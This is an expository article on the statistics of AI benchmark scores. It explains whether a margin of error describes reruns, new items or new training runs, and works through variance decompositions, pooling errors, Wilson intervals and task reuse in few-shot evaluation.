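# What a confidence interval on a fixed benchmark dataset says about generalisation

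## What does the margin of error on a benchmark score describe?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers measure an AI system. An item is one scored unit, such as an exam question, an image to label or a software bug for an agent to repair. The usual summary is accuracy, the share of items the system gets right, and some reports give it with a margin of error, such as 85% ± 2.2 points. The source of such a margin is fairly clear in an opinion poll, because the pollster asks a thousand voters in order to learn about millions. On a benchmark, the system has usually answered every item in the dataset, so it isn't obvious what remains uncertain.

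Consider an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, and suppose that it is deterministic, meaning that the same picture always gets the same label. It labels 850 of 1,000 test images correctly. Run it again and it gets 850. Run it a hundred times and it gets 850 a hundred times. The standard formula for right-or-wrong scores, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language-model tests, nonetheless gives a margin of

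1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points either way. Those 2.2 points can't describe reruns, since reruns don't vary. They can only describe other sets of 1,000 images: the scores this classifier would get if somebody went back to wherever the images came from and collected a new set of the same size.

Economists have made the same point about surveys. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) states that there is no sampling uncertainty when a researcher observes every unit in a population. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) adds that a descriptive quantity, such as an average of observed outcomes, is uncertain only because some units may not have been observed. If the 1,000 images are the whole population of interest, every unit has been observed and the correct margin of error is zero.

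For a language model, a margin of error could describe either the spread of scores across fresh sets of questions or the spread across reruns on the same questions. Reruns differ because the model generates text by picking each successive piece (a "token") at random from a probability distribution, so it can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Suppose that a model always answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets each of the other 300 right half the time. Its average score is again 85%, but one run might give 842 correct answers and the next 861. About 95% of runs land within 1.7 percentage points of 85%.

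Scores can vary a lot between reruns. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token and should, in theory, give the same output every time.

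Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model's answers repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercially hosted models still give varying answers, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced variation of this kind to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and changing the graphics processor or batch size changes the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then change too. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 hardware configurations. For one small reasoning model on the AIME'24 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was about 9 points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit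 format. Repeatability therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the hardware. Rounding errors have much less opportunity to grow in an image classifier that makes one choice per image than in a model that writes thousands of tokens.

### What "95%" means

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, here the average score, over imagined repeats of the procedure that produced it. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above. The estimand is the quantity the evaluator wants the score to estimate.

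The simple formula also assumes that items are drawn independently, so that drawing one item doesn't affect which others are drawn. Reading tests break this assumption when they ask several questions about one passage. Statisticians call a group of items that share a source, such as a passage, a cluster. For DROP, one such test, Miller calculated a standard error that allows for shared passages and found it was about three times as large as the one from the simple formula.

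The 95% is the procedure's long-run success rate. If somebody repeatedly drew 1,000 images at random from an archive of ten million, scored the classifier on each draw and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the classifier's accuracy on the whole archive. The one interval we have, 82.8% to 87.2%, either contains that accuracy or doesn't. Greenland, Senn and colleagues stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that the 95% is correct only if every assumption behind the calculation holds, including assumptions about how researchers chose which results to present.

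If two independent studies have the same standard error and no bias, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time. This is because both estimates miss the true value by some random amount, and the interval allows for only one of the misses. Reading the interval as a forecast of the next score is therefore a natural mistake.

### What a repeat changes

So a confidence interval always refers to imagined repeats, and Greenland and colleagues complain that it is often unclear which data "might have been observed". For a benchmark, a repeat could change the answers, the choice of items or the training of the model. The two made-up systems show how much the margin depends on what the repeat changes. The table gives the 95% margin for a single run, assuming that fresh items are drawn at random from a large population with the same mix of easy and hard items.

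| What changes on a repeat | What stays the same | Classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answers only | Items and model | 0 | ±1.7 points |
| Items and answers | Model | ±2.2 points | ±2.2 points |
| Training, items and answers | Training procedure | Unknown from one model | Unknown from one model |

Answer noise is variation in the score because a system answers the same item differently on different tries, and item-sampling noise is variation because the benchmark could have contained different items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise and data noise. Wang remarks that older probabilistic models such as classifiers have no interesting prediction noise, because they can just give their best answer. That may be why the distinction attracted little attention until language models made it hard to avoid.

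Evaluators choose the wording of the prompt and often use a second model as a judge to grade the answers, and either choice can change the score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) says that current practice at best reports intervals for repeated sampling at identical settings. In the paper's simulations, adding items narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the variation from prompt and judge, so the interval misses the true value more often as the dataset grows.

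*IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing enterprise AI systems, is unusually explicit about which imagined repeats its confidence interval describes. It estimates the performance of one fully specified system on a locked bank of tasks. It treats that bank as one output of the process that generated it, and the repeats are other banks the same process could have produced. The protocol needs this assumption because it resamples tasks to judge whether a difference is real, which would make no sense if the bank were the whole population of tasks. The paper explicitly says that the interval does not cover run-to-run variation or enterprise tasks in general.

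### Two estimands behind one score

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two quantities that a single score might estimate. Let pᵢ be the probability that a system gets item i right.

- Benchmark accuracy is the system's expected score on exactly the items in the dataset, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
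- Generalised accuracy is its expected score over the item population, the real or supposed larger set of items that the dataset represents. Statisticians also call this a superpopulation.

A fixed-dataset interval is a confidence interval for benchmark accuracy, and a population interval is a confidence interval for generalised accuracy. For the deterministic classifier, every pᵢ is 0 or 1, so its benchmark accuracy is known to be exactly 85% and the fixed-dataset interval has zero width. Its generalised accuracy is still unknown, and the ±2.2 points is the population interval.

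Repeated runs narrow the fixed-dataset interval much more than the population interval. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that enough independent attempts can make the uncertainty about a benchmark's own mean as small as one likes, but that uncertainty about untried tasks would remain even if the success probability on every benchmark task were known exactly. If the language model above were run on its test 100 times, the fixed-dataset interval would shrink from ±1.7 points to ±0.17. The population interval would shrink from ±2.2 to about ±1.4, and further runs would hardly change it.

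The right estimand depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The specific questions probably matter in their own right more often than Wang thinks. Wang limits this to unusual cases, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a list of important open problems. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) calls the fixed-dataset view natural in benchmarking and auditing, where people often build the evaluation set in advance and treat it as the population of interest. For example, an auditor who must report how a system handled 400 specified cases doesn't need to know how it would handle others. Most leaderboard readers, though, don't care about the particular questions, so the relevant quantity for them is generalised accuracy.

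The choice changes the calculation as well as the wording. The simple formula that gave ±2.2 points is valid for generalised accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary on NIST's website. *New Report* also compares language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The same set of answers can therefore support the claim that A beat B on this test without supporting the claim that A is better at questions like these.

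A population interval covers a system's performance on new items of the same kind as those in the benchmark. Generalising can also mean doing well on items of a different kind, which the interval does not cover. When the population behind the test differs from the one the system will meet, there is a distribution shift, and the margin of error does not account for it. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. Users bring the hard task in 75% of cases, so the agent's success rate in use is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. A benchmark with equal numbers of both tasks would put it at 50%. More attempts, or more items in the same equal mix, would only narrow the interval around 50%.

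*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about claims concerning professional work. Adding items to a benchmark gives a more precise estimate of performance on the operation it tests. But to support a claim about, for example, requests to a law office about termination clauses, an evaluator has to sample such requests by a written rule and score them against independently prepared criteria.

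### Three uses of "conditional"

Papers on this subject often use the word "conditional" to mean "with something held fixed", but they differ in what they hold fixed.

Miller writes the score on a fixed item i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. The conditional mean, xᵢ, is the model's average score on that item over many tries, and εᵢ is the random difference between one try and that average. For each of the 300 unsettled questions in the example, xᵢ is 0.5 and the conditional variance (the variance of εᵢ) is 0.25. For each of the 700 easy questions, xᵢ is 1 and the conditional variance is zero.

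In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) study few-shot learning, in which a system learns new categories from a handful of examples and researchers build hundreds of small tests from the same images. Their "closed" interval is the fixed-dataset interval, which describes repeats with the whole dataset held fixed. Their "open" interval is the population interval, which describes repeats with new data from the same distribution. They write that a closed interval gives "no insight into how well a method would generalize". Keller and colleagues use "generalize" in the same sense when they define benchmark accuracy as performance "conditioned on a fixed benchmark".

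In the literature on cross-validation, a technique that repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, researchers use "conditional" to mean that the training data, and therefore the trained model, are fixed. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, define Err_XY as the expected error of one particular trained model on a new data point, and Err as the average of Err_XY over all possible training sets. Err_XY is conditional, but it averages over new test points, so for the classifier it equals one minus generalised accuracy. The conditional variance of Lafargue and colleagues leaves out new test points. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "conditional" alone whether an interval covers new items.

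### Models and methods

Err_XY is the error of a model, which is one trained system, while Err is the average error of a method, which is the procedure that produces models from training data. Bates and colleagues observe that someone about to deploy a system cares most about Err_XY, while a researcher comparing training algorithms may care about Err. Even specialists can easily confuse the two. Many people use cross-validation to judge a particular model, but Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, it estimates the method's average error better than that model's own error.

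A score on a separate test set has the opposite limitation. The classifier's 85% ± 2.2 points describes only that one trained classifier. The margin does not account for how the score would vary if the same method were run with another random seed or training set, and testing the existing classifier on a million more images would not change that. Paired comparison has the same limitation. An evaluator takes the difference between two systems' scores on each shared item and computes the margin of error from those differences. If the two systems are single trained models, the result describes only those two models.

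## How do answer noise and the choice of questions add up?

The variances from answer noise and item-sampling noise add, so the combined margin of error is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. If answer noise alone gives a margin of 5.7 points and item-sampling noise alone gives 2.8, the combined margin is √(5.7² + 2.8²), or about 6.4 points.

Those numbers come from a made-up test of 200 items. A model gets half of the items right with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, so its benchmark accuracy is 70%. Suppose the 200 items are a random sample from a large population with the same mix. The model's generalised accuracy is then also 70%.

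### Splitting the variance of one answer

For a single answer, scored 1 or 0, to an item drawn at random, Miller's equation s = x + ε splits the score s into the model's success probability on that item, x, and the answer noise, ε. On every item, ε averages zero. For example, if x = 0.9, ε is +0.1 when the model is right and −0.9 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Let μ be generalised accuracy, the average of x over the item population. The distance between a score and μ is

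s − μ = (x − μ) + ε,

and squaring both sides gives

(s − μ)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)ε + ε².

The variance of s is the average of the left-hand side over all items and answers, so we need the average of each term on the right.

- (x − μ)² averages to Var(x), the variance of the success probabilities across items. In the example every item is 0.2 away from 0.7, so Var(x) = 0.04.
- 2(x − μ)ε averages to zero. On any one item x − μ is a constant and ε averages to zero, so their product does too. If the average is zero on every item, it is zero overall.
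- ε² averages, on one item, to that item's answer-noise variance σ². Averaging again across items gives E[σ²], where E means the average over the population. For right-or-wrong scores σ² = x(1 − x), which is 0.09 on the easy items and 0.25 on the hard ones, so E[σ²] = 0.17.

So Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²] = 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21. This decomposition is called the law of total variance. It holds even when the answer noise differs between items, as it does in the example.

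The total, 0.21, equals 0.7 × 0.3 because a single answer to a random item is right with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ) however the success probabilities are spread across items. This means you can't tell from a single run how the variance splits between answer noise and item sampling. A deterministic model that always solves 70% of the population and never solves the rest has Var(x) = 0.21 and no answer noise. If a model instead has x = 0.7 on every item, E[σ²] = 0.21 and there is no item-sampling noise. Both these models and the one in the example would get about 140 of the 200 items right, and all three have a population margin of 6.4 points for a single run. But the fixed-dataset margin is 0 for the deterministic model, 5.7 points for the model in the example and 6.4 for the model with x = 0.7 throughout.

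### From one answer to a benchmark score

Now let the model answer each of n items K times. If the K answers to an item are independent, averaging them leaves x unchanged and divides the answer-noise variance by K. If the items are independent draws, averaging over them divides everything by n:

population variance = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

With the dataset held fixed, the success probabilities don't vary from one repeat to the next, so Var(x) drops out:

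fixed-dataset variance = E[σ²] / (nK),

where E[σ²] is now the average over the items in the dataset. The 95% margins for the 200-item test, in percentage points, are:

| Answers per item | Fixed-dataset | Population | All answers treated as independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

The last 2.8 points come from the choice of questions. With unlimited answers we would know that the model's accuracy on these 200 items is exactly 70%, but another random draw of 200 items might not contain exactly 100 easy ones. The number of easy items has a standard deviation of about 7, and each easy item that replaces a hard one adds 0.4 expected correct answers. The resulting standard deviation is 2.8 correct answers in 200, or 1.4 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 2.8 points.

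### Why pooling the answers goes wrong

At K = 10 there are 2,000 answers, but Miller warns against pooling them because several answers to the same question aren't independent draws. Pooling them in the simple formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.21/2,000), or 2.0 points. This is too narrow for generalised accuracy, where the margin should be 3.3 points, and slightly too wide for benchmark accuracy, where it should be 1.8. It would be the correct population margin if the model had answered 2,000 different items once each.

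The error can be much larger in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models answer 99 recent LeetCode programming problems five times with each of two prompts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. For GPT-4.1, the pooled margin was 4.3 points, the population margin was 9.1 and the fixed-dataset margin was about 2.

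How badly pooling fails depends on the share of single-answer variance that comes from differences between items,

ρ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + E[σ²]),

which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. The pooled interval is too narrow for generalised accuracy by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ) and too wide for benchmark accuracy by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). In the 200-item example ρ is only 0.19, so pooling does little harm to the fixed-dataset interval. On the LeetCode problems the median ρ was 0.74, because models tended to solve a problem every time or never. On average, 80% of problems gave the same result on all five tries.

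Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models, using success probabilities modelled on the real results. The pooled 95% interval almost always contained benchmark accuracy, but it contained generalised accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time. A correct fixed-dataset interval contained generalised accuracy only 12% to 48% of the time. So someone who uses a fixed-dataset interval to estimate accuracy on new problems will be wrong more often than someone who uses the pooled interval.

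### How many answers per item?

Repeating items can cut the population variance by at most a factor of 1 + E[σ²]/Var(x), which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. In the 200-item example the ceiling is 5.25, so repetition can narrow the margin by at most 56%, and ten answers per item achieve most of that. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

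Extra answers would help much less on the LeetCode problems. The median ceiling was 1.34, so even unlimited answers would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. The ceiling depends on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues note that it would be higher on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. They mostly ran the models at temperature 0.3, and I expect the higher temperatures common in this kind of work would raise it too, though they didn't test that.

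If new items were free, it would always be better for the population interval to add an item than to repeat one. They usually aren't free, since somebody has to write and check them. Suppose an item costs c_p and an answer costs c_g. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive the most precise number of answers per item as

K* = √( (E[σ²] / Var(x)) × (c_p / c_g) ).

If an item costs as much as 100 answers, this gives about 21 answers per item in the made-up example but only about 5 on the LeetCode problems. The exact number of answers matters little, because precision changes slowly around the optimum.

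When the whole answer is a single token, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. This gives x directly and removes the answer noise, as if K were infinite.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes answer noise but, unlike averaging repeated answers, doesn't necessarily narrow the population interval. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the success probabilities, x, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model should always give its more likely answer, so every x becomes either 0 or 1, and Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 in both cases, so the population interval for one run is as wide as before, and repeats can no longer narrow it. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the score. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead, the expected score rises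 from 67% to 75%.

### Estimating the two variances

An evaluator doesn't know the success probabilities and has only a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each item and a column for each of the K answers. Let p̂ be the share of right answers in a row.

Let W be the average of K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂) over the rows. For the fixed-dataset interval, the estimated variance of the score is W/(nK).

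The factor K/(K − 1) corrects a bias. Suppose an item has x = 0.5, so its true answer-noise variance is 0.25, and the model answers it twice (K = 2). Half the time the two answers agree and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0, and half the time they differ and it is 0.25. The average is 0.125, and multiplying by K/(K − 1) = 2 gives the true value of 0.25. Wang points out that this kind of bias doesn't shrink as items are added, because every item has it.

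The population interval uses S², the variance of the n row averages around the overall score, calculated with a divisor of n − 1. The estimated variance of the score is S²/n. Nothing needs to be added for answer noise, because each row average already contains the noise of K answers, which makes the row averages more spread out than the true success probabilities. In the 200-item example with K = 10, S² would be about 0.04 + 0.017 = 0.057, which gives the 3.3 points in the table. Var(x) alone can be estimated as S² − W/K, though this estimate can be negative if the items barely differ in difficulty.

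With one answer per item, S²/n still works, but W can't be calculated because K − 1 is zero. A single run is therefore enough for an interval about new items, but not for one about the items the model has just answered, where S²/n gives only an upper limit on the variance. This is the main reason Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three answers per item, even on benchmarks where repetition adds little precision.

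Resampling by computer (the "bootstrap") gives similar intervals if the evaluator resamples the right thing. Redrawing whole rows, with all their answers, imitates a new choice of items. Keeping every row and redrawing the answers within it imitates a rerun on the same items. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the intervals from redrawing rows contained generalised accuracy 93.5% to 94.8% of the time. The intervals from redrawing answers contained benchmark accuracy only 86% to 91% of the time, because this method has the same bias that K/(K − 1) corrects in the formula.

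### The spread of a few whole runs

A common way to measure answer noise is to run the whole benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the scores. This estimates the right quantity, but imprecisely. Suppose the model in the example takes its 200-item test five times. The true margin for one run, from answer noise alone, is 5.7 points, but the margin estimated from the standard deviation of the five scores could easily be anywhere from 2.0 to 9.5 points. As an estimate of the variance, W has a typical error of about 4% when computed from the same 1,000 answers, compared with about 70% for the variance of the five scores.

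The two methods differ because the five totals discard which items the model got right, while each of the table's 200 rows gives a separate estimate of answer noise. Wang shows the effect in a simulation of 100 items and five runs, where every answer is a fair coin flip. Both methods are right on average, but the estimate from whole runs has a variance about 500 times larger.

W assumes that the answers to different items are independent within a run. If something affects a whole run, such as a change on the provider's servers between Monday and Tuesday, the run totals will vary more than W implies. Comparing the two estimates is therefore a useful check, though five runs are only enough to detect a large discrepancy.

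Neither method measures item-sampling noise, because the items never change. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for including only answer noise in its confidence intervals.

In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) report both kinds of noise for a small benchmark. They adapted a detective board game into 11 cases with 37 questions and marked each answer from 0 to 3. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 five times each and found a standard deviation between runs of 0.08. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, which gives a standard error of 0.89/√37 ≈ 0.15 for the choice of questions. The combined standard error is √(0.08² + 0.15²) = 0.17, so removing run noise completely would narrow the interval by only about an eighth.

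The 0.17 may be slightly too large. The 0.89 appears to describe observed question scores, which already contain some run noise, so adding the 0.08 would count part of that noise twice. If the question scores came from single runs, 0.15 would already be the total. With only ten runs in all, the true value of the 0.08 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15. Whole runs may still be the safer basis for estimating run noise here, because the model chooses the order in which to visit locations once per case, and that choice affects all the questions about the case, so their answers aren't independent.

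Leelawat and Griffin also converted the scores into percentiles of human performance. Their best estimate put GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile. The 95% interval went from the 45th to the 61st percentile when they resampled only the runs, and from the 34th to the 71st when they resampled only the questions.

### When there are too few items

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval if the average score follows a bell curve over repeats. By the central limit theorem, this becomes approximately true as the number of independent items grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the approximation is often too poor for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

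The interval clearly fails when a model gets everything right, because the estimated variance is then zero. For a perfect score on 20 questions, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 17 right out of 20, its upper end is 100.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

They also measured how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy, using simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual interval is least reliable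 when the test is small and accuracy is high, as they would be for a strong model on a small expert-written benchmark.

The remedy is simple for right-or-wrong scores with one answer per item. The usual method computes the standard error from the observed score, and this is why it collapses at 100%. The Wilson interval instead includes every candidate accuracy that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed score. If the true accuracy were 84%, for instance, the standard error on 20 items would be 8.2 points. A perfect score would be 16 points away, almost exactly 1.96 standard errors, so 84% is just inside the interval for 20 out of 20. Solving for both ends gives

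( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where p̂ is now the overall score and z = 1.96. For 20 out of 20 the interval is 84% to 100%, and for 17 out of 20 it is 64% to 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores, after tests on simulated and real data. However, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* found that Wilson's success rate fell to 89% in an extreme case, with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. For the 200-item example, the choice makes almost no difference. With 140 right answers, the usual interval is 63.6% to 76.4% and Wilson's is 63.3% to 75.9%.

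Wilson's formula doesn't solve the problem of repeated answers. Applying it to all nK answers at once gives another pooled interval, the one that Zhou and colleagues found to be wrong in both directions.

The fixed-dataset interval also has a small-sample problem, which having many items doesn't necessarily fix, because only items on which the answers vary contribute to W. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the formula with W did worst for the model that repeated itself most, where the nominal 95% interval contained benchmark accuracy 91.3% of the time. If every item gives the same result on all K tries, W is zero and the interval has no width. But a model with a 5% chance of solving an item will fail it five times in a row 77% of the time. A related problem affects measures that give a model many tries at each problem. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark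 binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), if some problems are never solved in the data, the upper limit on what the model could solve with far more tries stays close to 100%.

### What mixed models add

All the estimators so far work directly from averages and variances. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues compares this approach with generalised linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. The comparison used 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

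The algebra explains two points in NIST's summary of the GPQA-Diamond results. The simple interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes Var(x), and some pairs of models may differ significantly only in benchmark accuracy because its margin is narrower. Suppose two models like the one in the example score 3 points apart with ten answers per item. The fixed-dataset margin for the difference is 1.8 × √2, or about 2.6 points, so the difference is significant on these items. If the two models find unrelated items hard, the population margin is 4.7 points and the difference isn't significant. (If they find the same items hard, it is smaller.)

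A mixed model adds an assumption about where the success probabilities come from. In a simple version, each language model has a capability and each item has a difficulty, and

log( x / (1 − x) ) = capability − difficulty.

The analyst treats the questions' difficulties as random draws, typically from a bell curve, and estimates the capabilities and the spread of the difficulties together. NIST reports that, when the assumptions fit the data, this gives similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower intervals. If a benchmark consists of very easy and very hard questions with little in between, for example, a single bell curve describes them poorly and the interval may be too narrow. Mixed models offer some ways to check the fit.

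They also estimate the difficulty of each item. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

Mixed models split the variance in scores into a part between questions and a part within them. One set of the tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, and their performance varied more between questions. Right-or-wrong scores with the same average have the same total variance, so the first difference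 largely implies the second. To estimate generalised accuracy, extra runs would therefore help more on "Formal Fallacies", and new questions would help more on "Penguins in a Table".

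## Why does reusing the same test data narrow the interval?

In few-shot learning, researchers usually report a margin of error that shrinks as the number of tests grows. They can make as many tests as they like from the same images, so they can make the interval as narrow as they like without collecting new images. Lafargue and colleagues, who introduced the terms "closed" and "open", measured how much difference this makes.

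### How a few-shot test works

Few-shot researchers call each small test a task, or "episode". A typical task has five classes ("5-way"), five labelled examples of each ("5-shot") and 15 more images of each for the system to label ("queries"). It therefore uses 5 × (5 + 15) = 100 images, and only the 75 queries count towards the score.

The score on a single task depends heavily on which examples the system gets. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted an image model to tasks from EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, using one example per class. The 95% range for a single task ran from below 50% accuracy to above 80%. They complain that earlier papers often averaged only one to three tasks and gave no error bars, so a different random seed could change the ranking of methods.

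The standard remedy is to average over many tasks, which researchers build from one dataset like this:

1. Pick five of the test classes at random.
2. Pick 20 images at random from each class, five as examples and 15 as queries.
3. Let the system learn from the examples, and record the share of queries it labels correctly.
4. Put all the images back and start again.

Researchers report the average score over T tasks, commonly 600, with a margin of 1.96 × (standard deviation of the task scores)/√T. Lafargue and colleagues got 79.59% ± 0.52 this way for one system on DTD, a collection of texture photographs. That margin implies the task scores had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

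### The part of the variance that more tasks can't remove

Call the dataset D, the score on one task A, and the average over T tasks Ā. With D held fixed, every task is an independent draw from all the tasks that one could build from D, so

Var(Ā | D) = Var(A | D) / T,

where the vertical bar means "given". This is the variance behind the reported margin. The calculation is correct, but it describes repeats on the same images. The quantity it homes in on is E[A | D], the average score over every task one could build from D. This is the few-shot version of benchmark accuracy, and with enough computing time a researcher can find it to any precision.

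Few-shot researchers usually want to know something else. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026), for example, defines the target as expected accuracy over a distribution of tasks. That is generalised accuracy, and for this purpose the dataset is itself a random draw. The law of total variance from the previous section, applied to datasets instead of items, gives

Var(Ā) = E[Var(A | D)] / T + Var(E[A | D]).

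Drawing more tasks shrinks the first term. The second term doesn't contain T, so the variance can't fall below it. The second term measures how much benchmark accuracy would differ between the datasets somebody might have collected.

The spread of the task scores can't reveal this floor. If the photographs in DTD happen to be easier than usual, all 600 scores go up and the differences between them stay much the same.

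DTD's test set has 840 images, enough for at most eight tasks that share no images. The standard sampler draws 600 tasks containing 60,000 images in total, so it uses each image about 71 times on average. For comparison, if a system answered 840 separate questions with 79.59% accuracy, the simple formula would give an interval of ±2.7 points. An evaluator would need about 23,000 questions to narrow that to ±0.52.

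Nobody knows the true floor for DTD, but suppose it is a margin of ±2.7 points. The next table shows the effect of drawing more tasks under that assumption. The last column gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that would contain generalised accuracy.

| Tasks drawn | Reported margin | Population margin | Intervals containing generalised accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | ±2.5 | ±3.7 | 82% |
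| 100 | ±1.3 | ±3.0 | 60% |
| 600 | ±0.5 | ±2.7 | 29% |
| 2,000 | ±0.3 | ±2.7 | 16% |
| 20,000 | ±0.1 | ±2.7 | 5% |

After the first few hundred tasks, running more barely improves the estimate, but the interval keeps shrinking around a value that may be a point or two away from generalised accuracy. The extra computing therefore makes the interval a much worse guide to accuracy on new data.

A similar distinction applies to the bootstrap. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) resamples its test results 10,000 times and explains that this number controls only the precision of the simulation. The sample size is still the number of test examples, which is 45 for one of its datasets. Once few-shot tasks reuse images heavily, the number of tasks plays much the same role as the number of resamples.

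Any system's average score settles down as the number of test episodes from one dataset grows, whether or not the system would do well on other pictures. *Exploiting Target Knowledge from MLLMs for Robust Few-Shot Segmentation* (2026) tests a system that outlines objects in pictures, varying the number of episodes from 1,000 to 20,000, all from one dataset. The score is 74.3 with 1,000 episodes and averages 73.5 over the four settings, and the paper takes this consistency as a sign that the model "generalizes well". The experiment instead shows that 1,000 episodes are enough to estimate the score on this dataset to within about a point.

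### Nine datasets with and without reuse

Lafargue and colleagues estimated the open interval with a sampler that removes each task's images from the dataset and stops when fewer than five classes have 20 images left. They then computed a margin from the spread of results across these non-overlapping tasks, using Student's t distribution, which gives a wider interval than 1.96 standard errors when there are only a few tasks.

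They applied both samplers to nine image datasets from a collection called Meta-Dataset, with 600 tasks under reuse. They used two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINO, which turn a picture into a list of numbers (its "features"), and adapted each to the new classes in three ways:

- Logistic regression fits a simple classifier to the features.
- Nearest class centroid assigns a picture to the class whose average features are closest.
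- Fine-tuning also updates the network itself.

These are the results for CLIP with logistic regression, in percent:

| Dataset | Test images | With reuse | Without reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| VGG Flower | 1,425 | 98.30 ± 0.23 | 99.39 ± 0.84 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
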